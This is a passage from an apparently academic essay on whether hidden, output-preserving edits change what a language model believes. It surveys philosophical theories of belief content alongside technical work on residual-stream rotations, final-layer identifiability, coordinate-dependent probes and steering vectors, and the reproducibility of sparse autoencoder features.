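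On a functional-role theory, a state's content depends on what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) advocates this kind of approach. After the swap, v plays the role that u used to play, so v now stands for Paris, and the model believes what it did before, though the vehicle has changed. Whenever the role survives an edit, a representationalist with this theory agrees with a dispositionalist about what the model believes, and the flipped probe is out of date.

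According to Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Fodor's 1994 book gave up "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker, and turned to an informational theory. Such theories tie a state's content to what in the world it carries information about. The swap doesn't change a belief on this theory either, at least if the relevant information is what the state carries now. After the swap, v carries the information about Paris that u used to carry.

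Fodor kept the idea that mental processes are computations, which respond to the form of a representation and not directly to its meaning. The swap works because the later layers likewise have no access to what u or v stands for. Changing both the patterns and the way the layers respond to them can therefore preserve the whole computation.

Historical theories can give a different answer. On these theories, a state's content depends on how it came about, for instance on what learning or evolution made it indicate. During training, v came to indicate Rome. If that history still determines v's content after the edit, then text about the Eiffel Tower now puts the model into a state whose content is that the tower is in Rome. In that case, the hidden edit has changed a belief and the probe's reading is correct.

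That is a strange thing to say about a model that will still direct every visitor to Paris. A historical theorist can avoid saying it by arguing that the history belongs to the whole mechanism that produces and uses the patterns. The researcher gave v the job that u had in that mechanism, so v inherits u's content. This seems the better version of the theory, but it needs a principle for deciding when a state after an edit continues a state from before it, and different principles give opposite verdicts.

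History can matter to dispositionalists too. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth seem to have different beliefs, because they have lived among different liquids. Schwitzgebel replies that their dispositions also differ, because only the man on Earth is disposed to recognise water as the stuff he drank as a child. This doesn't support the claim that the swap changed a belief, because the model has the same training history before and after the edit.

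The table gives each account's verdict on an edit that leaves every output the same.

| Account | What settles the belief | Does the edit change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's dispositionalism | Dispositions to act | No |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Dispositions to act, infer and feel | No, unless it changes conscious experience |
| Interpretationism | The best rational interpretation of behaviour | No |
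| Representationalism with functional-role content | An internal state and its role | Only if the role changes |
| Representationalism with informational content | An internal state and what it carries information about | Only if that information changes |
| Representationalism with historical content | An internal state and how it came about | Possibly, depending on which state inherits the history |

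### Block's lookup machine

A role can disappear even though every output stays the same. The best-known example is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour, perhaps writing the replies as one particular aunt would give them. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

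The machine can respond sensibly to anything anyone types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The argument is about intelligence, but Block also holds that the machine has no mental states, so it has no beliefs.

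The same idea can be applied to an extreme, imaginary hidden edit, in which someone replaces a language model with a table that lists the model's output probabilities for every text it could accept. The table's outputs would match the model's, so no question could reveal the replacement. If Block is right, the replacement removes every belief the model had, so dispositions to produce text can't settle what a system believes.

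Critics object that the machine could not be built. Block cites George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 such sentences, the list needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including machines that could never be built.

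The reply is convincing against someone who offers a definition, but less convincing against someone who thinks of belief as a useful category for explaining systems that actually exist. Block considers this position too, and says it would have some force if anyone had given a reason to think that a purely behavioural notion of intelligence would help empirical research, but in 1981 he saw no such reason.

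In a note, Block credits Dennett with another reply, that intelligence could be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the searching required. This rules out the lookup machine, but Block answers that it also concedes the main point, since it places a condition on internal processing. He adds that the condition is hard to state properly. Some version of the machine might pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings might fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

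An interpretationist can concede that point. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a "supplemented" form of interpretationism, in which being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief only when certain background conditions also hold. One of those conditions could exclude giant tables. This wouldn't change the verdict on ordinary hidden edits, because altering one direction in a transformer doesn't make it any more like a table.

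A committed dispositionalist could instead accept that the machine believes things. Schwitzgebel notes that, on purely behavioural views, even a block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted as a believer does. He doesn't hold such a view, because a table or a piece of wood with no experiences would lack part of what he counts as belief.

Block requires only that an intelligent system's processing not be of certain impoverished kinds. He imagines Martians who behave exactly as we do but process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. The lookup machine counts against the principle that only outputs matter, but it gives no reason to think that a small hidden edit changes what a model believes about the Eiffel Tower. To show that the edit does this, a representationalist still needs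 a theory of content on which it changes what the model represents.

### Networks with no separate state for each belief

Ramsey and colleagues challenge the idea that there is a state to edit. They argue that common sense treats beliefs as separate items that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions, a set of claims they call propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. If beliefs are like that, it should be possible to remove one without changing the rest.

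They then describe a small neural network that judged whether 16 statements were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with about 70 adjustable numbers. After training, it gave outputs above 0.9 for the true statements and below 0.1 for the false ones. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. But no part of the network stored any one statement. Its judgement of each statement depended on many numbers, each of which also helped it judge many others.

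The researchers trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout, and nothing in the second corresponded to the added statement. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one statement played a causal role in such a network's answer. They argued that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

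The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because separate training runs can produce different weights even on identical material. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra statement. A more direct test would be to try removing one statement from a single network and check whether the network retains the others.

If the argument applied to language models, they would have no beliefs of the kind that common sense describes, so a hidden edit couldn't remove or alter one. A dispositionalist could find nothing troubling in the same networks. The second network accepts one more statement than the first, so it has one more of the dispositions that make up belief.

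Ramsey and colleagues discuss several replies, including that a belief could be the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes a statement. They answer that the pattern exists only during that processing, whereas people believe that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it. Another reply is that a belief could be a disposition to produce the pattern. They accept that a disposition would last, but object that the dispositions in their network are inseparable, so one can't be active in an inference while another stays idle, as Clouseau's two beliefs can.

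They also concede that a network might store statements separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. They say that finding a hidden code like this in a network would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they could reasonably leave it to critics to find one.

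Researchers can now use interchange interventions to test whether a particular piece of information affected a particular answer. Ramsey and colleagues thought a similar question made no sense for their network. In Barez and colleagues' account, some components matter a great deal to a fact that the model also holds elsewhere, which places the model between the network in the 1990 paper and the word processor. This account makes the 1990 argument harder to apply to language models, but it doesn't show that they store each fact separately enough to satisfy common sense as Ramsey and colleagues describe it.

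Other critics deny that common sense requires any such thing. Bogdan argues that everyday talk of beliefs is a social practice for sharing information about one another, and that it doesn't presuppose any particular architecture of the mind. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics doesn't support our ordinary idea of middle-sized objects, but nobody concludes that there are no tables or chairs. A theory of networks could likewise fail to support our ordinary picture of beliefs without showing that beliefs don't exist.

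Schwitzgebel offers a related answer to the Clouseau example. People say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition, so saying that someone acted "because" of a belief doesn't commit anyone to separate inner causes. This seems right, but it doesn't fully explain the thought that Clouseau used one belief and not the other, since he was disposed to use either.

### Predicting a model's answers from one number

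Interpretationists need to know whether treating a model as a believer predicts what it does, and they can leave open how the network stores facts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) tested this by asking whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

They used three kinds of case. In the first, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the others, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions produced the higher average result. They used 500 cases of each kind and gave every model 16 prompts about each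 case.

One prompt asked for a numerical probability and two asked for a rating or a range. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Some of these described the same choice in different ways. A model might have to act if the probability was above 33%, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet at two to one. A perfectly consistent agent that cared only about average results would make the same decision each time.

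Smolin and Wilder called the hidden degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt, they assumed that

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β can differ between prompts but stay the same from case to case. With α = 2.77 and β = 4, for example, a model is equally likely to answer yes or no when z is one third. It answers yes about 94% of the time when z is 0.5, and about 6% of the time when z is 0.2.

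The restriction matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. Reading z as a degree of belief is reasonable only with a simple rule of this kind. The researchers also tried a more flexible rule and a version with two hidden numbers, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

They estimated the rules from one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of comparisons put in the right order, and chance is 0.5. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower, and those models' answers depended more on how the choice was worded. Many of them were less likely to say yes when the prompt described the choice as a bet, an effect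 that was largely absent in the strongest model.

When Smolin and Wilder estimated the rules in two domains and tested them in the third, predictions for the most capable models stayed highly accurate. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models were too inconsistent to have beliefs* about most things, although they came close on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Smolin and Wilder's findings suggest that the strongest models have since become considerably more consistent, at least in one-off decisions like these.

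The inferred belief can depend on a model's reasoning as well as its weights. In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. Comparisons of a model's beliefs before and after an edit therefore have to allow for differences that reasoning produces without any edit.

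None of this is direct evidence about a model's internals. Smolin and Wilder say that they don't try to settle whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They inferred z entirely from outputs, so an edit that leaves the probability of every output the same can't change what their method would infer, apart from random variation between samples. This is true even if the edit changes a truth probe's readings.

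An interpretationist doesn't see this as a gap in the evidence. If having a belief just is being predictable in this way, then inferring z from a model's answers already measures its belief, and looking inside could only help explain how the model produces those answers. The study also supplies some of what Block found missing in 1981, by showing that beliefs attributed from behaviour alone can support accurate predictions in new situations.

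But a lookup machine whose giant table held the output probabilities of the strongest model in the study would get the same scores. An interpretationist who agrees with Block that such a machine believes nothing has to add a condition about internal processing, and then look inside the language model to see whether it meets that condition.

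## Changes of coordinates that leave every output the same

Researchers look for signs of belief in a language model's weights and activations, but these numbers are partly arbitrary because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A researcher can change the coordinates a model uses internally, much as a mapmaker can redraw a map's grid without moving any towns. This changes nearly all the model's weights and activations but none of its outputs. A probe fitted to the old coordinates may then classify true statements as false. Researchers understand this kind of hidden edit better than any other because they can prove that it leaves every output the same.

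### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation turns all activations in the same way and keeps their lengths and the angles between them. In symbols, it multiplies each activation h by a matrix R for which RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. (Mirror reflections also meet this condition and work just as well.) If someone rotated the activations and did nothing else, later layers would misread them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the outputs stay exactly the same if everything that touches the residual stream changes to match:

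| Part of the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a token | e | Re |
| Matrix that reads from the stream | W_in | W_in Rᵀ |
| Matrix that writes to the stream | W_out | R W_out |
| Constant added when writing | b | Rb |
| Readout, with one row per token | U | U Rᵀ |

Following one layer shows why this works. Before a layer reads from the stream, it normalises the activation. Under RMSNorm, a common method, it divides the activation by its length and multiplies by a fixed constant. A rotation doesn't affect length, so norm(Rh) = R norm(h). The new reading matrix then undoes the rotation:

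(W_in Rᵀ)(R norm(h)) = W_in norm(h)

The attention or feedforward step therefore works on the same numbers as before. These steps are not linear, and most would give a different result if they received rotated numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not matter here, because the rotation is absent while the steps run and returns only when the layer writes. The new writing matrix rotates the layer's update z, and since Rh + Rz = R(h + z), the stream is again a rotated copy of the original. This repeats at every layer, and the readout undoes the rotation at the end.

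The result is exact only under certain conditions. RMSNorm usually includes a learned scale for each coordinate, which ties the model to its original axes. The compression method in *QuaRot* (2024) removes this dependence by first absorbing the scales into neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which gives the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) a special role. Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models into equivalent RMSNorm models before rotating them.

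The rotation also has to be the same at every layer, because each layer adds its update to what earlier layers wrote. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this on a small, untrained transformer. Applying one shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them considerably.

### The rotation in numbers

Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the readout has the row (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", so the scores are 2 and 1. A truth probe for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has weights (1, −1) and gives 2 − 1 = 1, which counts as "true". Rotating everything by 90 degrees turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x).

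| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Readout row for "Paris" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Readout row for "Rome" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Scores for "Paris" and "Rome" | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Reading of the old probe, (1, −1) | 1 | −3 |
| Reading of the rotated probe, (1, 1) | | 1 |

Only the coordinates have changed. In this example the probe was measuring the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and that lead is still 1. The old probe now classifies the statement as false, as if the model had lost its belief, but a probe rotated along with the model gives the same reading as before.

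A nonlinear step in the middle makes no difference. Ignoring normalisation, suppose a feedforward unit takes the dot product of the activation with (1, 1) and, if the result is positive, adds that multiple of (0, 1) to the stream. In the original model, the dot product is 3, so the activation changes from (2, 1) to (2, 4). In the rotated model, the unit uses (−1, 1) for the dot product and adds a multiple of (−1, 0). The dot product is again 3, and the activation changes from (−1, 2) to (−4, 2), which is (2, 4) rotated by 90 degrees.

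The swap of the "Paris" and "Rome" patterns in the previous section was also a change of coordinates, and only some historical theories of content allow that it changed a belief. A rotation makes that conclusion much harder to accept, because most rotated activations match no pattern the model learned. A theorist who ties content to the old patterns would have to say that the model lost nearly all its beliefs at once, even though it still answers every question as before.

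Developers do rotate models on purpose. Ashkboos and colleagues did it to find directions they could delete, and removed up to 25% of the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks. The rotation leaves the outputs the same, though the deletion changes them slightly. A truth probe from the original model would be useless on a randomly rotated copy, because its weights would typically be almost at right angles to the correctly rotated ones. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine similarity between the two would typically be about 1/64 in size.

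A rotated model can still come to behave differently from the original after further training. Plain gradient descent keeps the two equivalent, because the updates rotate along with the weights. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the update to each stored number separately, so its effect depends on the coordinates. Gong and colleagues used this dependence to train language models about 1.3 times as fast as with a standard version of Adam, by choosing the coordinates in which to compute each update. Anyone who counts a model's response to further training as part of what it believes would therefore have to accept that a rotation can change its beliefs, or explain why the choice of training algorithm shouldn't matter.

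### What identical outputs guarantee at the final layer

A change of coordinates leaves a model's outputs the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that the converse holds for the final layer under stated conditions, so two models with the same outputs differ there only in their coordinates, however different they are otherwise.

Let h(x) be the first model's final state for input x, with d coordinates, and let U be its readout matrix. Let h\*(x) and U\* be the same for the second model, also with d coordinates. The theorem assumes that

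- the two models give every token the same score on every input, so U\*h\*(x) = U h(x);
- the first model's final states span all d dimensions, and don't all lie in some smaller subspace;
- each readout has rank d, meaning that it has d tokens whose rows point in independent directions.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix A such that, for every input,

h\*(x) = A h(x) and U\* = U A⁻¹

The proof mostly consists of solving equations. The scores of d tokens with independent rows give d linear equations in the d coordinates of the final state, so they determine the state. Since both models give the same scores, each model's final state is a fixed linear function of the other's.

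If the readout also adds a constant to each token's score, the relation becomes affine and can include a shift t, so h\*(x) = A h(x) + t. A similar result covers models that have the same probabilities but not the same scores. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so all the readout rows can shift by a common vector. This result requires the differences between readout rows to span all d dimensions.

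*All or None* (2024) reviews several older related results, then weakens their assumptions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model easily meets conditions of this kind. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but only on the order of a thousand coordinates.

If an edited model still meets the theorem's conditions and gives the same scores as the original on every input, its final states differ from the original ones by at most a change of coordinates. Every linear probe of the original final state then has a counterpart for the edited state that gives the same reading on every input, so the edit can't have removed anything that such a probe could detect. If the edit also left the readout unchanged, the final state can't have changed at all, because the scores and the readout together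 determine it. With a full readout, the three-number edit to the Eiffel Tower activation in the first section would therefore have changed the probability of some other word.

In practice, researchers can show only that outputs are nearly the same, so it matters how they measure the difference. Lee and Kondor prove that if the root-mean-square difference between the scores is at most ε, some linear map matches the final states to within ε/σ. Here σ measures how strongly the second readout responds to changes in its least sensitive direction.

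Two models can have nearly equal output probabilities even when their final states are far from any linear match. Nielsen and colleagues constructed such pairs, with output probabilities as close as one likes. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives unlikely tokens little weight, so two models that are almost certain of the same next word can score the remaining words very differently and still count as close. Agreement on only the models' top answers would be even weaker evidence of a linear match.

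### Why the theorem stops at the final layer

The proof depends on a linear readout being the only step between the final state and the scores. Inner layers feed into attention and feedforward steps, which are nonlinear and can discard information. Lee and Kondor say that extending the result to inner layers would require showing how these later steps constrain the earlier activations, and that the right kind of equivalence for those layers may not be affine.

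Two networks can always give the same output even when no change of coordinates relates their inner activations. Suppose both receive a pair of numbers (a, b) and output only a. The first has the inner activation (a, 0) and the second has (a, b), and in both a later step discards the second coordinate. No change of coordinates turns (a, 0) into (a, b), because the first network has already lost b. A probe for b would therefore work only on the second network.

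Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this gap in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. They showed that these networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, and different functions with similar ones. A network could generalise well or tolerate noise in its inputs without using a particular representation, but tolerating noise in its weights did restrict which representations it could use. If something similar holds for language models, identical outputs alone won't narrow the range of internal representations, though some pressures in training may narrow it.

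Truth probes usually read inner layers, so the theorem doesn't settle the most common case. A probe's result on an inner layer can flip because of a rotation, or because an edit removed or replaced something that the outputs didn't depend on.

### Claims that depend on the choice of coordinates

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue from these symmetries that a claim about a model's internals is about one particular way of writing the model's function down, rather than the function itself, if a reparameterisation can make the claim false without changing the function. They therefore want researchers to say which changes they regard as mere redescription before making claims about what a model represents.

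Attention provides the main example of a coordinate change that leaves every output the same. Each attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another called a key at each position it can draw on. The dot product of the query with a key is a score that determines how much information the head takes from that position. If the query is (4, 1) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 5 and 3. Changing the matrices that produce the queries and keys can halve the first number in every query and double the first number in every key. The query then becomes (2, 1), the keys become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the scores are still 5 and 3.

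The two keys were at right angles before the change, and now their cosine similarity is 0.6. A researcher who took right angles as a sign that the head represents two words as unrelated would draw opposite conclusions about two models whose outputs are always the same. In general, any invertible linear change to the queries leaves the outputs the same if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which rules out some of these changes. Yao and colleagues show that the remaining changes can still alter the angles between keys.

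The choice of coordinates can affect how a model runs as well as how a researcher describes it. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the cosine similarity between stored keys to decide which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that it could discard the keys for different words in two models that had been computing the same function. They propose comparing keys by how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced the other, which gives the same answer in all coordinates. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) likewise recommends working with quantities that don't depend on coordinates, such as the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the scores.

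Refitting a measurement in the new coordinates doesn't always solve the problem. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested a method that uses a model's activations to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method estimates how many dimensions the passage's activations occupy by comparing them with copies in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately, so its estimate depends on the choice of coordinates.

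Karasan rotated the internal coordinates of five language models in five ways each and confirmed on test prompts that the output tokens stayed the same. But the method's verdict changed for 26% of passages in the median comparison, even though Karasan recalculated the estimate after every rotation. Repeating the method with new random shuffles but no rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts. Two alternatives that use only lengths and angles gave the same scores after rotation, apart from tiny numerical errors, and were about as good as the original method at recognising the evidence.

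Lengths and angles are guaranteed to stay the same only if rotations are the only changes of coordinates allowed. Just before a linear readout, any invertible linear change leaves the outputs the same, provided the readout is adjusted to match. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such changes in small image classifiers. Before and after each change, Cain listed the ten images whose activations were most similar to those of each image. The predictions stayed the same, but only about 72% of the images on either list were on both.

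One objection is that training produces a single set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that this makes the geometry a fact about those weights and the training that produced them. To claim anything more general, a researcher would have to show that the same geometry appears in other training runs.

The argument doesn't settle the dispute between dispositionalists and representationalists. Representationalists don't claim that beliefs are properties of the input-output function, so they could accept every step. But those who think a belief is an internal state with a certain role still need evidence about that role, and a reading that changes with the choice of coordinates can't provide it.

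### Probe directions and steering directions

A probe's weights and a steering vector change differently when the coordinates change. If activations change from h to Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, because it is a difference between activations. A probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, for the probe to give the same readings. Researchers often treat the two as the same kind of thing because both are lists of d numbers. Yao and colleagues cite studies that add a probe's weights to a model's activations to steer it.

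For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ is the same as A, so the 90-degree example couldn't show that probes and steering vectors transform differently. Stretching a coordinate does show it. If the probe and the steering vector are both (1, −1), the probe gives a reading of 1 on the original activation (2, 1), and adding the steering vector raises that reading by 2. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation and halving the first number in each readout row leaves the outputs the same. The activation becomes (4, 1), the steering vector becomes (2, −1), and the probe becomes (½, −1). The probe's reading is still 1, and adding the new steering vector still raises it by 2.

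The probe and the vector started as the same list of numbers, but the stretch made them different. In the original model, adding the probe's weights raises the score for "Paris" by 1 and lowers the score for "Rome" by 1. In the stretched model, adding the new probe's weights raises "Paris" by only ¼ and lowers "Rome" by 1. Pushing the activation along the truth probe is therefore a different intervention in each model, even though the two models give identical outputs when unedited.

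Stretching the residual stream of an RMSNorm model would change its outputs, so this argument doesn't rule out treating the two kinds of direction alike there. But the direction that best separates true from false statements need not be the one that changes how a model treats them. If a researcher pushes activations along a probe's weights and the answers stay the same, the model may not use what the probe detects, or the push may have been in the wrong direction.

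### Coordinates and algorithms

A change of coordinates keeps every step of a computation and alters only the numbers that express it. But two models can produce the same outputs by different steps. One might store the Eiffel Tower's location, while another works it out from the location of the Champ de Mars. If their outputs matched on every input, Lee and Kondor's theorem would still relate their final states by an affine map, because it applies however each model computes them. A match at the final layer therefore can't show that an edit changed only the coordinates. Showing that requires a match throughout the model, such as a single rotation that accounts for the changes to every matrix.

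Most edits would fail this test. Methods such as ROME change a few matrices without compensating changes elsewhere, so they don't rotate the residual stream. When a truth probe flips after such an edit, a researcher can fit a new probe to the edited model and test it on held-out statements. If the new probe works as well as the old one did, the information is still available at that layer, and the old probe's reading was a poor reason to think the model had lost a belief. However, the model might be using that information differently or might have stopped using it. A pure change of coordinates doesn't alter what a model computes or how it computes it, but this leaves open whether a model that reaches the same answers by a different algorithm still has the same beliefs.

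## When two internal features count as the same feature

Few edits are pure changes of coordinates. Researchers who edit a model usually report that they found the feature for a certain claim and changed it. For that to be true, another researcher should be able to find the same feature again, and there has to be a way to tell that it is the same one. Much of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

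### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation into a list z of numbers, one for each dictionary entry. The function σ keeps these numbers from being negative and makes most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds up the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers call each entry a latent, or often a "feature". Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to ĥ.

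In the original design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in z)

so the SAE has to reconstruct the activation accurately with as little total activity as possible. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers.

This objective doesn't always favour one dictionary over another. Suppose activations have three numbers, and compare two dictionaries:

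- the first has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1);
- the second has the directions (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

The activation (1, 4, 1) has coefficients 1, 4 and 1 in the first dictionary, and 3, 3 and 0 in the second. Both reconstructions are exact and both sets of coefficients add up to 6, so the penalised objective gives them the same score. The scores also tie on every other activation that both dictionaries can reconstruct exactly without negative coefficients.

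Edits based on the two dictionaries differ, however. Removing the second latent of the first dictionary leaves (1, 0, 1), while removing the first latent of the second dictionary leaves (−1, 2, 2). Two researchers could both report removing "the feature for X" after making different changes to the model. Using the phrase therefore assumes that something other than the researcher's choice of dictionary determines which feature is meant.

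The model's activations can show which dictionary fits better. If the model often produced activations like (0, 4, 0), the second dictionary would need a negative amount of its third direction to represent them. The SAE doesn't allow negative amounts, so the first dictionary would fit better. Researchers can check whether real activations distinguish the dictionaries in this way by training several SAEs on the same model and comparing the results.

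### Different dictionaries from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They then paired up the latents of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both picked out the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (In the three-number example, no latent would pass, because the closest pairs reach only 0.67.)

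Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds when they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents still had a clear meaning, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

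The amount of disagreement depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the activity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Different seeds then gave very different latents, and the reconstructions led to different activations in the later layers than the originals did. When they also required the later layers' activations to match the originals, the latents became similar across seeds again. Matching outputs therefore did not determine a single set of features, even though the model's weights were fixed.

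Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, compared with Paulo and Belrose's figures of 30% and 42%. The higher figure may come from the smaller dictionary, the different models and layers, or the looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions.

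Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents harmed its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to mention word fragments, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and broader groups of meanings.

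Taken together, the unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in every run, and the main directions of that subspace in one run accounted well for the unstable latents of another. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but the latents they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

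Most of the signal sits in latents that nearly every run finds. This counts against the most sceptical reading of the 2025 study, that the method mostly invents SAE features. A control experiment supports this, because the stable share collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a convincing label that a latent reflects something the model learned.

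A more modest scepticism is still reasonable, because SAEs with the same design may agree because they share its assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that an SAE's design determines which concepts it can find. A model might also use one subspace in two ways. For example, it could represent a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits might use the direction for "elephant" while others use the direction for "size". A list of animals and a list of attributes would each describe the whole subspace, and an SAE that reliably found one list would leave out the other.

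A latent for a single fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, would be active on very little text. In GPT-2, unstable latents were active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%), so researchers who edit a single-fact latent have particular reason to check that it reappears.

### Models trained separately

Separately trained models are harder to compare, because nothing makes them use the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine versions of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, trained with different random seeds. When McCann applied an SAE trained on one version to the others, its reconstructions at most layers were worse than guessing the average activation. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer. After this rotation, the same SAE captured 85% to 99% of the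 variation in the other models' activations. A tiny transformer trained to check brackets gave similar results.

The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so a direction's coordinates in one model don't help locate its counterpart in another. These rotations relate different models whose weights and outputs don't match perfectly, whereas the reparameterisations in the previous section were exact.

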